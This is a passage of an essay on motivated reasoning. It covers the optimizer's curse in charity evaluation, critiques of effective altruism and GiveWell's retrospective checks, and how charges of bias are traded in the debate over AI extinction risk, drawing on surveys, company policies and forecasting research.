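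The last case, which has the clearest numbers, concerns the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people if, for example, a nuclear war blocked out the sun. ALLFED's own model gave about a 95% chance that an extra dollar for this work would do more good than an extra dollar spent on reducing the risk from AI. When Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, put his own estimates into the model, the figure fell to about 50%. For the hundred-millionth dollar it fell from 60% to 15%, though he thought 15% was probably too low. Zhang rightly counted this as a downgrade, but Sempere still found the case for working on the problem "relatively solid." Not every revision lowered the figures, since a version of the model by the researcher Anders Sandberg had given about 100% and 80%.

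Zhang argued only that these cases are what one would expect to see if motivated reasoning were common, not that they proved his point. That leaves open how likely they would be if it were rare. If honest analysts would have produced nearly as many downgrades, the cases are hardly evidence. In a version posted on LessWrong, he warned that his own wish to find such evidence had influenced which cases he found. When a reader pressed him on this, he agreed and said that the theoretical part of his argument was stronger than the examples.

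### Disappointment without a motive

Honest analysts would have produced quite a few. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the top one should expect disappointment. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because an option usually comes top by having the luckiest error.

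The effect is larger when the estimates are rougher. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models projects whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives and whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 50. The project with the highest estimate typically saves about 50 fewer lives than estimated, an overestimate of around 25%. The post then adds speculative projects that are no better on average but have errors four times as large. A speculative project now has the highest estimate 93% of the time, usually without being the best project, and a donor who ignored all the speculative projects would save nearly twice as many lives.

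Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind. If that average is zero, this means multiplying the estimate by

α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)

where the two σs are the standard deviations of the errors and of the true effects. With errors of 50 and true effects of 100, α is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. With errors of 200, α is 0.2, and the same estimate becomes 50. The difficulty is that nobody knows these spreads for real charities. GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, makes some adjustments of this sort (it multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13, for instance). But as GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* admits, its researchers don't know whether the adjustments are right, because they can seldom observe the true values.

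Zhang explained in the replies that he had cut the optimizer's curse from the post, and that counting errors can't easily distinguish it from motivated reasoning. If an option ranked first partly by luck, the errors in its evaluation will lean in its favour even without motivated reasoning.

Re-estimating the rejected options might help distinguish noise from motivated reasoning. If noise is the only problem, projects with low estimates should look somewhat better the second time, and the winners should look worse. If staff inflate estimates for projects they are attached to, they should overestimate their favourites whether or not they chose them from a long list. By this test, the consultant's story is better evidence of a motive than most of Zhang's own cases, since the consultant had only one device to assess. ALLFED is harder to judge, because its founders may have chosen their cause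 for its high estimated value.

ALLFED was also one of very few longtermist organisations that had published a model anyone could criticise. Sempere commented that it wasn't "uniquely terrible, but rather uniquely transparent," and Zhang added the remark to his post. If only organisations that publish their models get downgraded, a list of downgrades is little evidence about the rest. Zhang answered that the shortage of published numbers is itself a fault, because verbal judgements leave even more room for wishful thinking and are harder to check.

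Zhang had also noted that organisations almost never conclude that their own work isn't worth the money. A commenter from Open Philanthropy reported a different experience. Whenever they investigated a project meant to reduce AI risk, it seemed nearly as likely to do harm as good, so they ended up mostly funding work to train people and gather knowledge. Zhang replied that a funder has less pride invested in any single project, and guessed that most people working on AI governance were more optimistic. Another reader mentioned Galef's Center for Applied Rationality, which taught people to reason with Bayes' rule in 2012, decided that this was achieving little, and dropped large parts of the course. Such verdicts do occur, then, though these two come from a funder judging other people's projects and an organisation that could change what it taught without closing.

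Another objection was that some of these organisations just aren't very good. Zhang replied that incompetence should produce errors in both directions, and he didn't think anyone would find as many in the opposite direction. The prediction is reasonable, but he had tested it only on cases he already found suspicious.

### Who bothers to criticise

One of Zhang's three conditions was the shortage of respected critics outside the movement. In *Motivation gaps*, the blogger titotal (2024) suggested that such a shortage can come from a difference in motivation, even if the critics are right. Christians go from door to door because they think souls are at stake, while most atheists have less reason to spend time persuading others. Someone who judged religion by these visitors and the rudest atheist forum online would hear polished arguments from Christians and jeering from atheists, but would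 learn very little about whether God exists.

Effective altruism has the same imbalance. People who think a cause is enormously important will work on it full time and prepare answers to every objection, while most people who find the case unconvincing drop the subject. The few who write long critiques tend to have other reasons, such as anger at harm they think the movement does, political hostility, dislike of its leaders, or fun. titotal, who is sceptical of the movement, admits to the last two. Insiders write more politely, but those who depend on the movement for their jobs and friends will find it hard to conclude that "my heroes are foolish and all my friends should be fired."

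This doesn't mean that the less motivated side is usually right. As titotal points out, the people who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were the more motivated side, and they were correct. The sceptical side can also put in a lot of effort, as fossil fuel companies did when they funded denial of climate change. One commenter doubted that paying people who write hostile articles would get them to write careful ones, since careful work seems to come from people who care about the truth. Another replied that motivation can be necessary for careful work without being enough.

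titotal suggests imagining how strong the sceptics' case would be if they too had a hundred full-time advocates, and giving careful criticism more attention when it does appear. The movement hadn't always done so. A hostile magazine article by the philosopher Leif Wenar drew replies from some of its best-known figures, while a rigorous paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability, got a few comments. Zhang's post was popular, but one admirer wondered whether people were upvoting it to feel open-minded, and whether they would have been so generous to an outsider.

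### Remedies, and what came of them

Zhang most wanted changes to institutions. He proposed that the movement pay independent people to evaluate its main organisations, that organisations reward staff who dissent, and that newcomers learn to be sceptical before they have much to lose by it. He left Open Philanthropy off his list because so many people depended on its money that he didn't think an independent assessment was realistic. He also thought it might help if a larger number of committed members worked outside the movement, but he hesitated to recommend this because he believed most people who could work inside it would do more good there.

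He also recommended personal efforts like Galef's, though not as the main defence. He distrusted attempts to fix an institution's thinking by appealing to individual sacrifice. The consultant's experience supports him, because someone who feels objective has no obvious reason to start checking. Self-checks also don't remove selection bias, since the founder of a bitcoin company is still one of the people who guessed highest, even if he reasons impeccably.

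If the charge is true, donors might try to correct for the bias by lowering every estimate. Zhang thought this would help a little, but only to the extent that the bias is predictable. If every charity's estimate were 2.6 times too high, donors would still rank the charities correctly. Donations go to the wrong charities when some estimates are inflated more than others, and donors usually can't tell which estimates are the most inflated.

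A year later Zhang criticised the post more harshly than most of its readers had. He said he had treated the movement as a single group, although a small core makes the most important decisions and had made few, if any, of those he criticised. He had also looked only at things people did, when failing to act might be the larger problem. He said in his defence that private reasoning and inaction are hard to criticise. But he knew of no decision that had improved because of the post, and concluded that it probably hadn't been worth the time. One reader disagreed, noting that eleven other posts and the announcement of a 2022 contest for criticism of the movement had cited it. This didn't change Zhang's mind, because he thought citations mattered little if they didn't help anyone think better.

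In replies to the original post, Zhang suggested a proper test: going through all of the movement's impact assessments, or a representative sample, and recording the biases in them. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest substitutes come from global health, which Zhang hadn't followed closely and expected to be less biased. After running a contest for outside critiques, GiveWell expected the entries to shift some money between programmes but not to change which ones it recommended. In 2025 Coefficient Giving ran a set of GiveWell's grants through its own model and rated them 1.11 times as cost-effective, on average, as GiveWell had. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the two organisations are close, and Coefficient Giving is now a very large funder of GiveWell's recommendations, as it announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*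 (2026).

Checking what happened to the money is a better test, and GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes several such checks. In 2020 GiveWell gave $17 million to New Incentives, which pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring children for vaccination. GiveWell predicted that the grant would prevent about 4,000 deaths and now estimates that it prevented about 8,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much per child as expected. Part of the saving came from the fall of the Nigerian currency, which GiveWell's hopes could not have affected. The figure of 8,000 is still an estimate from a model, since nobody ran a new trial.

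By contrast, GiveWell overestimated how many people would use a programme's chlorine dispensers, which are installed beside water sources. It had expected about half of the people nearby to use them, but the true share was closer to a sixth. The charity's own monitoring had greatly overstated use. GiveWell thinks that the charity's staff departed from the written procedure, probably in how they chose households to visit and how they read the chlorine tests, and that three or four such biases multiplied together. The biases compounded as in the consultant example, though the staff may have been cutting corners without hoping for any particular result. GiveWell became suspicious only because it had paid for a separate study that happened to cover some of the same parts of Kenya.

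## Charges of motivated reasoning in the dispute over AI risk

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way GiveWell could eventually check how many people were using the chlorine dispensers. People who disagree about AI risk often end up discussing each other's motives instead.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, used the name Bulverism for the habit of explaining why an opponent holds a view without first showing that the view is wrong. He mocked the habit in an essay first published in 1941, in which he invented Ezekiel Bulver, who at five heard his father explain a fact about triangles and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody. Suppose a man does his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Lewis pointed out that the only way to learn whether this is wishful thinking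 is to check the arithmetic. If the arithmetic is wrong, it then makes sense to ask what the man was hoping for.

Most people can't examine a company's unreleased AI models and have to rely on what others say about them, so it is reasonable for them to ask what the speaker has to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer with shares in the company calls a model safe 98 times in 100 when it is safe and 60 times in 100 when it isn't. If a listener starts at even odds, her reassurance should raise the probability that the model is safe only to 98/(98 + 60), or about 62%. She calls a model dangerous 40 times in 100 when it is dangerous and twice in 100 when it is safe, so her warning should raise the probability of danger to 40/(40 + 2), or about 95%. Her warning is therefore much stronger evidence than her reassurance. But the listener has to know which answer the shares favour,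 and critics of the AI companies disagree about whether money makes staff understate the danger or exaggerate it.

### Shares in the company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough, and most of their early staff came from the AI safety community. Some prominent people in that community now see the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows "believe that Anthropic is the most likely company to get everyone killed."

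The charge is that people at companies building advanced AI have money, status and friendships that depend on believing the work is acceptable. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for helping invent deep learning, writes in an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, that he himself "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" because he loved his research. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody else would find a fix in time. He now urges safety-minded staff to quit, though he grants that they have real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. The same worry applies to outside safety researchers who take the companies' money, since they would find it awkward to conclude that their funders should stop.

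Money evidently hasn't stopped staff at AI companies from believing that AI could be catastrophic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI has reportedly given a figure of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories gave up fairly little, since the statement asked for the tools and not for a slowdown.

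If the shares bias people's reasoning, they more likely affect the step from "this could kill everyone" to "and I should help build it." Bengio says each American company believes that it must develop the technology first because only it would use the technology morally. That belief lets people who fear the technology keep working on it. Bengio also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, who described a different justification. Coxon said colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible.

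Anthropic replies that a company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful development sells and rivals have to match it. This could be right regardless of what anyone's shares are worth, but it makes the company's conduct relevant. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over that conduct between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin's complaints included $500 billion in computing deals, a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and a new version of the company's safety policy. The new policy dropped a promise to slow down or stop, regardless of what competitors did, if Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance about the risks.

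Amodei answered by listing safety measures that had cost Anthropic money or political goodwill. The company had backed a California AI safety law when regulation was very unpopular, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the Pentagon and refused to sell to companies based in China. Amodei noted that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of these. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases circumstances forced the company to act as it did.

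The dropped promise is the most useful item on either list because Anthropic made it before keeping it became expensive. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility, which may be true, and stronger competition could explain one such revision without motivated reasoning. That explanation would be less plausible if the conditions for stopping loosened every time the company came close to meeting them. A long and costly pause under a rule written in advance would count heavily against the charge of motivated reasoning.

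The best evidence about an individual employee would be a note written before they joined, saying how dangerous they thought the work was and what would make them leave. Resignations are weaker evidence than they seem. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent evaluator, and then warned in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI smarter than any human. But alarmed people are the most likely to resign, so comparing those who left with those who stayed can't show how owning shares affected anyone's opinion.

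Bengio has a stake too. He is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was growing more optimistic now that he saw a fix, and in October he wrote that he had "never been more confident" that the world was on a path to controllable AI. An outsider who has to rely on his word should give more weight to his belief that AI is dangerous, which went against decades of his own work, than to his confidence in LawZero, which serves his interests.

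### Danger as advertising

Other critics think AI companies benefit from warning that AI is dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of this claim before arguing against them. The first is that the warnings are good advertising, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second is that talk of extinction takes up news coverage that might otherwise go to plagiarism and water use. The third is that if AI is too dangerous for most firms to handle, governments may restrict it to a few large, well-connected ones.

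The journalist Amanda Shendruk defends a version of the second. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), she objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific although no data support it, and argues that such figures distract from what is really going on. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in a survey on the subject, made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought people were using vague extinction scenarios as a "smokescreen" for urgent existing problems.

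Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks all these stories are clearly false, because people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which he says over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or some similarly permanent loss of human power. The 2023 round of the same survey, with 2,778 respondents, supports his claim slightly less. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was put, so "over half" matches only the top of that range. The median answer was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, though even 5% is a remarkably high chance for researchers to give of such an outcome from their own field's work.

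The survey also allows a rough comparison between people with and without a commercial stake. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says the median was at least 5% for researchers in industry and for those in academia. This supports Alexander's claim that outsiders worry too, though the two medians could still differ.

Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 replied, so people alarmed about AI might have been more likely to answer. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median answer, 5%. A critic might also suspect that the organisers, who have links to the AI safety community, wanted to please their funders. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that such work is easy to fund and that her team doesn't seem to think about funders much when making decisions. The second point is weak, since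 the motivated reasoners Kunda describes also feel objective, and the vague invitation is a better safeguard against bias.

Alexander then looks at what people believed before they had anything to gain. In a transcript from October 2013, Amodei debates how to prevent an AI catastrophe with Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worried competition would push safety aside. Others have warned at some cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although that put about $2 million in equity at risk, and Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, quit Google in 2023 to warn people full-time. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor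 Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he resigned.

This reply is convincing against the charge of deliberate deceit, because Amodei was speaking eight years before he had a company to market. It is less convincing against the charge of unconscious bias. The 2013 discussion shows that he already believed AI was dangerous, but not whether he would have judged his own company to be the right one to build it. Selection could also explain a good deal. People who think AI will be immensely powerful are more likely than others to start AI companies, just as people with the highest hopes for bitcoin started the bitcoin firms in Zhang's example.

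People can also sincerely worry about a danger and still propose a remedy that suits them. Calvin complained that Anthropic's draft bill would have made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. But Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of the Californian law than the one that passed. Supporting rules that would cost a large company more than its small rivals counts against the theory that the company warns of danger to keep those rivals out. The theory would be more plausible if a company regularly toned down its warnings when legislators proposed rules that would bind it too.

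Its share prospectus, Nolan notes, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." This is weak evidence for either side, because companies list everything that could go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning need not be boasting, as a cynic might call it.

### Doom as a faith

Another charge is that belief in an all-powerful AI has become a religion for people who think they have none, with a godlike being and a promise of eternal life. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave perhaps the best statement of it in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He also defended being wary of arguments one can't answer. If strangers in robes came to the door with an irrefutable case for joining them, he said, most people would take the robes into account. Cegłowski argued about the machines as well as the believers,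 so the talk isn't pure Bulverism. For instance, he doubted that greater intelligence guarantees control, since Stephen Hawking would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier.

Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever* treats Silicon Valley's visions of the future as an ideology of salvation by technology. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026), Kohout, who spent years building and researching AI, responds to the headlines about Coxon by explaining the beliefs that circulate in the tech world.

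The resemblance to religion is weak evidence about AI. Any account of the end of civilisation will share features with the Book of Revelation, even a true account of what a large nuclear war would do. The comparison is more useful as a warning about how groups form opinions. One person's view of AI risk hardly changes what happens to the world but may affect their friendships. Kahan expected identity-protective cognition in such situations.

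Estimates of the risk do rise steeply as the group becomes more self-selected. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5%. At a February 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields, the median among 59 attendees was 25%, for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos arguing for those ideas, and then polled them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among the audience for a talk at Harvard, before the talk began. The paper says self-selection probably explains part of the gap between this audience and the researchers, along with differences in wording and two years of progress in AI.

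These gaps could reflect loyalty, but people who study a danger may also know more about it, and people who already fear it are more likely to study it. The researchers who had hardly thought about the subject still said 5%, which is good evidence against the claim that the whole fear comes from a faith, since they had had little exposure to it. Their answer doesn't support estimates of 25% or 80%. Bengio and Hinton also fit the charge poorly, because they came to the belief late and it meant regretting their life's work.

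Religious groups have sometimes responded to a failed prophecy by setting a new date and believing as firmly as before. If people who fear AI did the same whenever a dated prediction failed, that would support the charge of motivated reasoning. The charge would be weaker if they lowered their estimates after good news even though their friends didn't. A study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a little movement of this kind in 2023. It asked a small group of people worried about AI and a small group of sceptics to discuss the question for about two months. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 fell from roughly 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed near 0.1%. Neither group persuaded the other, but much of their disagreement turned out to be about the long run, for which they had started with very different expectations. Their disagreement therefore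 seems to come more from prior beliefs than from loyalties.

### Sceptics with something to lose

People who dismiss the risk can have motives too. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, published an essay that described the AI risk movement as an apocalypse cult and suggested that some of its allies stood to profit from regulation. He may have been right about some of them, but he stood to lose from regulation himself. Alexander mentions in brackets that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried." This is a small example of Bulverism, because Alexander hints at a motive without arguing the point.

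Alexander's test for Amodei also applies to LeCun. LeCun had been calling such fears overblown for years before he started his company, so the company can't be the source of his opinion. But he spent those years running AI research at Facebook, later Meta, and a researcher may want his life's work to be harmless whoever employs him. Bengio admitted to that motive, and he had no large AI company to protect. His admission is the most direct evidence that the charge is sometimes true of people who dismiss the risk, but it is one man's memory of his own thinking, given after he had changed sides. He says he changed his mind when ChatGPT came out and he saw how far the technology had advanced, as an unbiased person with a mistaken forecast would also have done.

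A sceptic of AI risk could make the charge easier to test by saying in advance which result would worry them. If that result arrived and they found a new reason why it didn't matter, that would look like motivated reasoning, especially if they wouldn't have thought of the reason beforehand. The charge would be weaker if they raised their estimate of the risk, or if sceptics with no career or money in AI gave the same reasons for their confidence.

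### What wishes do to forecasts

Most of these charges assume desirability bias, the tendency to rate an outcome as more likely because one wants it. The bias looks large outside the laboratory. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found that in American presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, voters expected their own candidate to win by about four to one. But voters also hear mostly from people who agree with them, and some may come to prefer whoever seems likely to win.

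Controlled experiments have found a less consistent effect. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl pooled these experiments in 2007 and found a reliable bias when people guessed whether the next card from a pack would win them money, but little good evidence that wishes changed the probabilities people gave. A wish may sway a yes-or-no guess without changing how likely someone thinks the outcome is. Most forecasts about AI risk are probabilities, so the card experiments may exaggerate how much wishes affect them.

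The effect can be large when there is a lot of evidence and it is open to interpretation. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and predicted what a judge would award, up to $100,000. They all read the same documents and could earn a bonus for accuracy. When people learned their role before reading, those playing the injured man predicted about $18,600 more than those playing the defendant. When they learned it after reading, the gap was about $6,900. Since the experimenters assigned the roles, prior belief can't explain the difference. Many AI researchers are like the people who learned their role first, because they already have a job, an employer and a reputation when they read the evidence about risk.

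Ben Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay studied the effects of wishes and expectations separately before the 2016 presidential election, which was possible because many of Donald Trump's supporters wanted him to win but expected him to lose. People changed their forecasts more after seeing polls that favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not the polls matched their expectations.

Almost nobody wants humanity to go extinct, so desirability bias should lower everyone's estimates of the danger. Anyone who thinks that people who expect catastrophe have inflated their estimates must therefore point to another motive, such as fear, the wish to belong to a group or the wish to be proved right. Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn found in 2009 that people rated a very bad outcome as more probable than a milder one, even when shown the same objective odds for both, provided that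 somebody could do something about it. Underestimating a preventable disaster is usually a worse mistake than overestimating it, so people may raise their estimates to be safe. People who work to prevent a catastrophe are in that position. An engineer who hopes that her model will cure diseases and earn her money has reasons to underestimate the danger, and some people do both kinds of work and so have motives in both directions.

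Forecasts of the speed of AI progress are the nearest thing to a test of these charges, because some can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of results. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as their interests would suggest. But AI experts underestimated the pace, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on world politics and no particular stake in AI, gave some of the slowest forecasts. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem as difficult as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, which its AI agents had found. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in 2025,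 the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy." A reader who trusted the superforecasters over the company leaders because the leaders owned shares would have ended up with the worse forecast.
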